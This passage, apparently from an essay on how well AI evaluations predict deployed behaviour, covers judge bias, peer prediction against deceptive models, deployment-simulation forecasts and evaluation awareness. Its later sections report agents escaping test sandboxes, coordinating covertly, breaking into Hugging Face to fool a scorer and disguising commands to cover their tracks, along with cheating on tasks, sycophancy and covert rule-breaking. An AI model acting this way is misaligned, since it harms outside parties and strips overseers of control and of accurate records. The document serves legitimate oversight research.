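A biased judge can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an evaluator uses its answers as the marking key. Model A is right on all of those questions and on another 5% of the set, and model B is right on all of them and on another 10%. If the judge and a model both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer, so the model is marked correct. Model A therefore scores 95% (80% that both get right plus 15% that both get wrong), while model B scores only 90% (80% plus 10%), even though model B is more accurate.

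Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but the ranking of the ten best still changed substantially when the answer key came from Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right. The pattern of the judge's mistakes mattered more than their number. In a simulation, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random left the ranking almost unchanged.

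Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same kind of favouritism in language models that act as judges. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. An evaluator choosing between two judges of similar accuracy should therefore prefer the one whose mistakes differ more from the system's. Asking several similar judges to vote doesn't help much, because they tend to miss the same errors.

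### Tasks that a computer can mark

One way to avoid expert labels and biased judges is to use tasks whose answers a computer can work out. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), language models set each other questions of the form "what does this code output?" A sandbox runs the code to find the right answer. The model that sets the question also writes nine wrong options, and every model, including the setter, chooses from the right answer and three of the wrong ones. The researchers repeat each question with different options until a model's success rate is stable.

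A game has 50 rounds, and each model writes one question per round. The instructions encourage each model to write questions that it can answer and its competitors can't. A filter rejects any question too similar to the same model's earlier ones, so a model can't win by repeating one kind of question. A rating system similar to Elo then ranks the models by their answers.

Gould and colleagues tested six models and found that weaker ones could consistently rank stronger ones. A weak model only needs to write a program that separates the others. Running the program in a sandbox gives the correct answer, so the marking doesn't depend on whether the weak model could answer. In a smaller test with four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Claude 3 Haiku last, regardless of what the models writing the programs knew about earlier rounds.

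The sandbox can run every program to the end, so it isn't weak in computing time. SKATE shows that an evaluator doesn't need skill if it has enough time and the task has a definite answer. The models could write questions that suited their own strengths, so the results can depend on which models write them. Predicting the output of code is also a narrow task. Gould and colleagues argue that many reasoning problems can take this form, but it is much harder to turn the question of whether an essay is misleading into a program.

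### Checking one alleged error at a time

Mathematical proofs are often too long for a person to check completely, but a person can check a single step. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this difference. An answer counts as correct unless another model finds an error that an adjudicator confirms, such as a counterexample to one line of a proof or two lines that contradict each other.

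In the first stage, a model writes a question and its own answer, and all the other models look for faults in both. A single confirmed fault removes the question. In the second stage, the other models answer the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each question looks for faults in their answers. It can also object that an answer leaves out steps a reader would need to check it. A panel of uninvolved models votes on each alleged fault, and people decide when the panel isn't unanimous.

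Marro and colleagues tried this on eight models in mathematics. The rankings were stable when they resampled the results, and correlated with the models' scores on ordinary tests. They also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced people as adjudicators. That is encouraging for weak evaluators, but the rankings don't measure how many wrong answers the adjudicators missed.

The method assumes that the adjudicator never confirms a false accusation. It also requires that a wrong answer contain an error someone can point to in a short excerpt, which is usually true in mathematics and programming but often isn't in political advice. Even in mathematics, a wrong answer could pass every stage if all eight models tended to miss the same kind of error.

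### Weaker models against opponents

The systems discussed so far had little reason to hide their faults. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied four games in which a weaker model, the guard, tries to stop or detect a stronger model working against it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with that ability.

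The guard may do better by working in stages. It first checks a model only slightly stronger than itself. If that goes well, the checked model becomes the guard for a still stronger one. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed, so two stages with an 80% chance each give only 64% overall. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game. These are the chances of success when the final opponent is 400 Elo points above the first guard, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time:

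| Game | What the guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger opponents. Debate does best because better judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. But 51.7% is a modest result, because a judge tossing a coin would be right about a single two-sided debate half the time.

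Backdoor Code is the closest to ordinary checking, because the guard inspects a finished program before anyone uses it. The low figure of 10.0% presumably comes from extending the fitted lines to attackers stronger than any tested, because in the games actually played, even the strongest attackers won no more than about half the time against the weakest guards. More capable attackers won more often mainly because their backdoors were more likely to work. When a backdoor did work, a more capable attacker was no better at hiding it from the guard.

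All four games are artificial. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and the "escape" was role-play in which a third model decided what happened. The percentages are best used to compare kinds of oversight. A guard's chance of success depends heavily on the task, so a gap in general ability that is manageable in one game can be nearly hopeless in another.

### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

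*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests a method called peer prediction, which needs neither expert labels nor a judge that understands the answers. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say three, but the answer is four, because going around the larger circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three won't expect anybody to say four. A person who knew no mathematics could therefore identify the better-informed one by asking each to predict the other's answer.

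Asking for predictions directly would let a participant predict honestly and still lie about the answer. The version for language models therefore uses the answers themselves. A separate model, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how likely one participant is to give its actual answer. It then reads another participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant's score is

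log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

If the estimate rises from 10% to 40%, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Each participant's total is the sum of these scores over all pairs. The expert never decides whether an answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward. When beliefs differ, honesty remains approximately optimal if there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population. The proof does not cover a group of participants who lie together.

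In the main experiments, copies of one model were told to answer questions either honestly or deceptively. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap widened, even beyond 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone barely needs the witnesses, but one who can't is helped a lot by honest testimony and misled badly by lies, so honest and lying witnesses get very different scores.

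Results varied between pairs of models. An expert with 360 million weights scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-weight model above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. But a 3-billion-weight expert scored the honest copy of a 7-billion-weight model higher on only 44%, which is worse than guessing.

Detecting dishonesty is also different from detecting mistakes. Qiu and colleagues separately measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion weights:

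| Weights in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, peer prediction on average scored wrong answers higher than right ones, while ordinary judging worked best with the largest judge. Correlations with a right-or-wrong result tend to be low. Averaging over whole subjects gives a higher correlation of 0.50, but the subjects range from about 0.8 in mathematics to −0.56 in general knowledge. An evaluator would need some questions with known answers to find out which method suits a subject.

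Qiu and colleagues also used peer prediction as a training signal. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores from a 135-million-weight expert, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. An ordinary judge with 7 billion weights was less effective in the same role.

Collusion remains the main weakness. When at least two of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A much smaller expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Several copies of one model, or several models with the same false belief, could earn high scores for wrong answers because each one's answer would help the expert predict the others'.

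### Outputs that can wait

An evaluator doesn't have to predict what a model will produce if nobody has to use the output until the evaluator has judged it. For example, a company can wait to add a program to its product until the program passes its tests, and a mathematician can wait to publish a proof until others have checked it.

Someone still has to forecast how often the judge will fail. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is harmful and the judge catches 95% of these. If the judge is as reliable in use as in testing, one output in 20,000 will be harmful and get past it. But if a system can keep submitting new versions of a harmful output, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the system is more likely than not to get one through within 14 attempts. Limiting resubmissions would therefore reduce this risk more than a slightly better judge would.

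Judging an AI agent's output can't prevent harm from actions the agent has already taken, such as transferring money or deleting files. For some actions, a developer can make the agent propose each one and wait for approval, so that the evaluator has an output to judge first. This slows the agent down, and the evaluator must still work out what the action would do. The amount and the recipient may be enough to judge a bank transfer, but to judge a change to a power grid's software, the evaluator has to predict how the grid will respond, which may be as hard as predicting the agent.

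Nor does judging remove the need for a forecast before release, because a developer can then judge only the outputs from tests.

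## Pre-release tests compared with behaviour in use

After a model is released, its developer can compare its behaviour with what the tests led them to expect. If the two differ, the evaluator may have lacked the skill or knowledge to see a problem. The tests may also have left out the conditions in which the problem appears, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. These causes need different remedies, so it matters which one explains the difference.

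### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
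2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader, the older model GPT-5, label each reply for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

Because the inputs are real, the test and use distributions should nearly match. These are some of the results, as rates per 100,000 replies:

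| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.)

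The median error over all 20 categories was a factor of about 1.5, and 15 forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were all too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The worst, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21.

Assuming that every rate would stay as it was for GPT-5.2 would have taken much less work than the simulation and been about as accurate, with a median error also of about 1.5. This "no change" forecast did slightly better on the study's main score, which penalises a forecast for making the observed counts unlikely, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The simulation was more useful where behaviour did change, but an evaluator doesn't know in advance which rates will change. For example, the simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates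 changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

Deployment simulation did clearly better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether the rate of each kind of forbidden content would rise or fall. The usual tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which one of these rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the usual tests in 7. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any of the test prompts, so the tests couldn't show a change.

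To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies to real users. If the simulated environment had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference between their sampling software and the software that runs ChatGPT. The calculator hacking forecast therefore seems to have failed because of the test conditions, and there is no sign the model was hiding anything.

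OpenAI registered a set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, the ones in the table, on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the results couldn't have influenced the new forecasts. The March forecasts didn't beat "no change" either.

A more serious limitation is that the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it missed half of all lies, it might forecast 100 lies per 100,000 replies and later find 100. The forecast would look perfect, although the true rate would be 200 both times. The evaluator in this study has enough computing time to run the new model but depends on an older model to recognise misbehaviour. For several categories, the grader also relies on the new model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal what the model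 is doing.

The automatic search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that the search would have caught it before release. They had no comparable case of a rare or well-hidden behaviour. Like any sampled test, the search would probably miss very rare failures.

### Forecasts by outsiders and forecasts for agents

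Outside evaluators can't read ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) therefore repeats the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. For six kinds of misbehaviour related to tool use and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An outsider without current data can therefore make a rough forecast for ordinary chat, but not for agents.

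Agents are harder to simulate, even for a developer, because they read files, run programs and change things outside the conversation. To avoid damaging live systems, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a third model the real and simulated versions of an agent's work and asked which was real. At first, the third model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had a copy of the code, the original record and examples of past responses.

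OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a developer's report on the model's tests and risks, applies the method to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work and forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. When OpenAI monitored actual use inside the company, it saw an increase of similar size. The forecast was successful, although OpenAI both made and checked it.

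According to the card, OpenAI also published forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, but could not compare them fairly with the rates in use because it had since changed its simulation too much.

### Models that recognise tests

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, in three ways for GPT-5.2:

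| Measure | Real conversations | Tests for misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 62–76% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. The separate copy seemed to identify tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a typical name. It spotted ordinary tests of ability just as easily, so the problem isn't limited to scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

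In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they are aware of being tested. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement, so an evaluator who relied on the 0.4% could underestimate how often the model takes covert actions in use.

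Evaluators mostly detect test awareness by reading a model's reasoning, so a model that recognises a test without writing it down will look unaware. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the system card warns against simply taking the lower rate as good news.

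On OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, metagaming was slightly more common in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. The newer model was also slightly better at controlling its written reasoning when instructed to, for example by avoiding certain words. It succeeded in 1.3% of cases when the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, so they don't show that the model was hiding its awareness of being tested. But if a model mentions tests less often, that is only weak evidence that it recognises fewer of them.

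### Tests that are too short

An evaluator can also run out of tests that are hard enough. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

Another problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks. METR (2026) calculated three values for its time horizon, each based on a different way of scoring the attempts that involved cheating. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that interval runs from less than two days to almost six years of work. METR doesn't regard any of the three values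 as robust.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it came mainly from the developer and from earlier models.

This gap arose because the evaluator had too few long tasks and the model cheated. Cheating makes a model's abilities harder to measure, but it is also evidence of what the model will do when stuck. METR had concentrated on abilities, not alignment.

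### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had done well in the company's standard tests and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. None of the tests it used to make that decision measured sycophancy.

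Ordinary users noticed this problem within days, so the evaluators didn't need to be more capable than the model to see it. There is also no indication that the model concealed it. OpenAI had measured other things, including whether people liked the replies, a measure that can favour a model that flatters them. Deployment simulation might have helped, but only if someone had told the grader to look for sycophancy or the automatic search had found it.

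### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, agents running them escaped from their isolated test environments and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The GPT-5.6 system card, which OpenAI published on 9 July while this was under way, stated that GPT-5.6 Sol had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself in testing.

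The incident doesn't directly refute that claim. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that it never intended to release. The company describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. It is also debatable whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target in the card's sense.

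Some earlier tests had given partial warning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it access and told it to attack. The system card also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor. The published tests did not predict that agents would attack an outside company without instructions, or that hundreds of them would do it together.

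The incident happened under conditions very different from ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that protect its public products, and the agents that drove the incident used extremely large amounts of reasoning. Many of these agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. The rate of attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A simulation based on ChatGPT conversations could therefore have accurately predicted behaviour in ChatGPT without giving any warning of the incident.

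OpenAI's testers were also less skilled than the agents at finding security flaws. They had checked the isolated environment and considered it secure, but the agents found flaws that nobody at the company knew about. A forecast that the agents would stay inside was reliable only if the testers had found every flaw the agents could find.

OpenAI had evidence that it failed to use, so lack of skill doesn't explain everything. In late May, a team there noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how important this discovery was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

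OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes a similar claim about the safeguards on its public products. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. A fairer test would measure how well the same monitoring catches a different kind of incident.

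### What investigators found afterwards

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. However, OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Information about the earlier warning signs and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network therefore comes mainly from the company.

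In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists what she had got wrong before the investigation. She knew about the attack and had read OpenAI's first statement, but thought a few agents had escaped separately. In fact, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked on the attack. Since an expert could be this wrong about the attack after it had happened, it isn't surprising that nobody forecast it in detail.

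She had also wrongly assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks. They had already found a way to work out the answers, but expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the effort couldn't have raised the agents' scores.

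The agents' attempts to fool the scorer also affected the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained commands the agents had disguised as other commands. Most of these were obvious small trials, but Cotra couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Comparing a forecast with later behaviour requires an accurate record of that behaviour, and a capable system may be able to alter the record.

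### How often do forecasts fail?

The Hugging Face incident is one of many. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst cases.

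A list of incidents can't show how often pre-release tests are wrong. If tests had failed to predict 10 of these 44 incidents, that would be a poor record out of 20 forecasts and a very good one out of 10,000, but nobody has counted the forecasts. Correct forecasts that nothing will go wrong rarely lead to an investigation or a news story. Developers also supply most of the figures and decide which comparisons to publish. The GPT-5.4 study is more informative in this respect because Williams and colleagues fixed a list of 20 categories beforehand and reported the result for every one, including the unfavourable results.

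If a developer decides not to release a model, there will be no public use to compare with its test results. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Withholding it amounts to a forecast, which may be correct, that it would have overstepped those limits unacceptably often in use.

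If developers usually withhold the models that do worst in tests, most of the forecasts they can check will be forecasts of good behaviour. They will find out if a model that passed the tests misbehaves in use, but seldom whether one that failed would have behaved well. OpenAI could partly check its forecast for GPT-6.1 Astra by monitoring limited internal use, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, its staff use models differently from the public, and since the Hugging Face incident even internal use has required precautions that may change how a model behaves.
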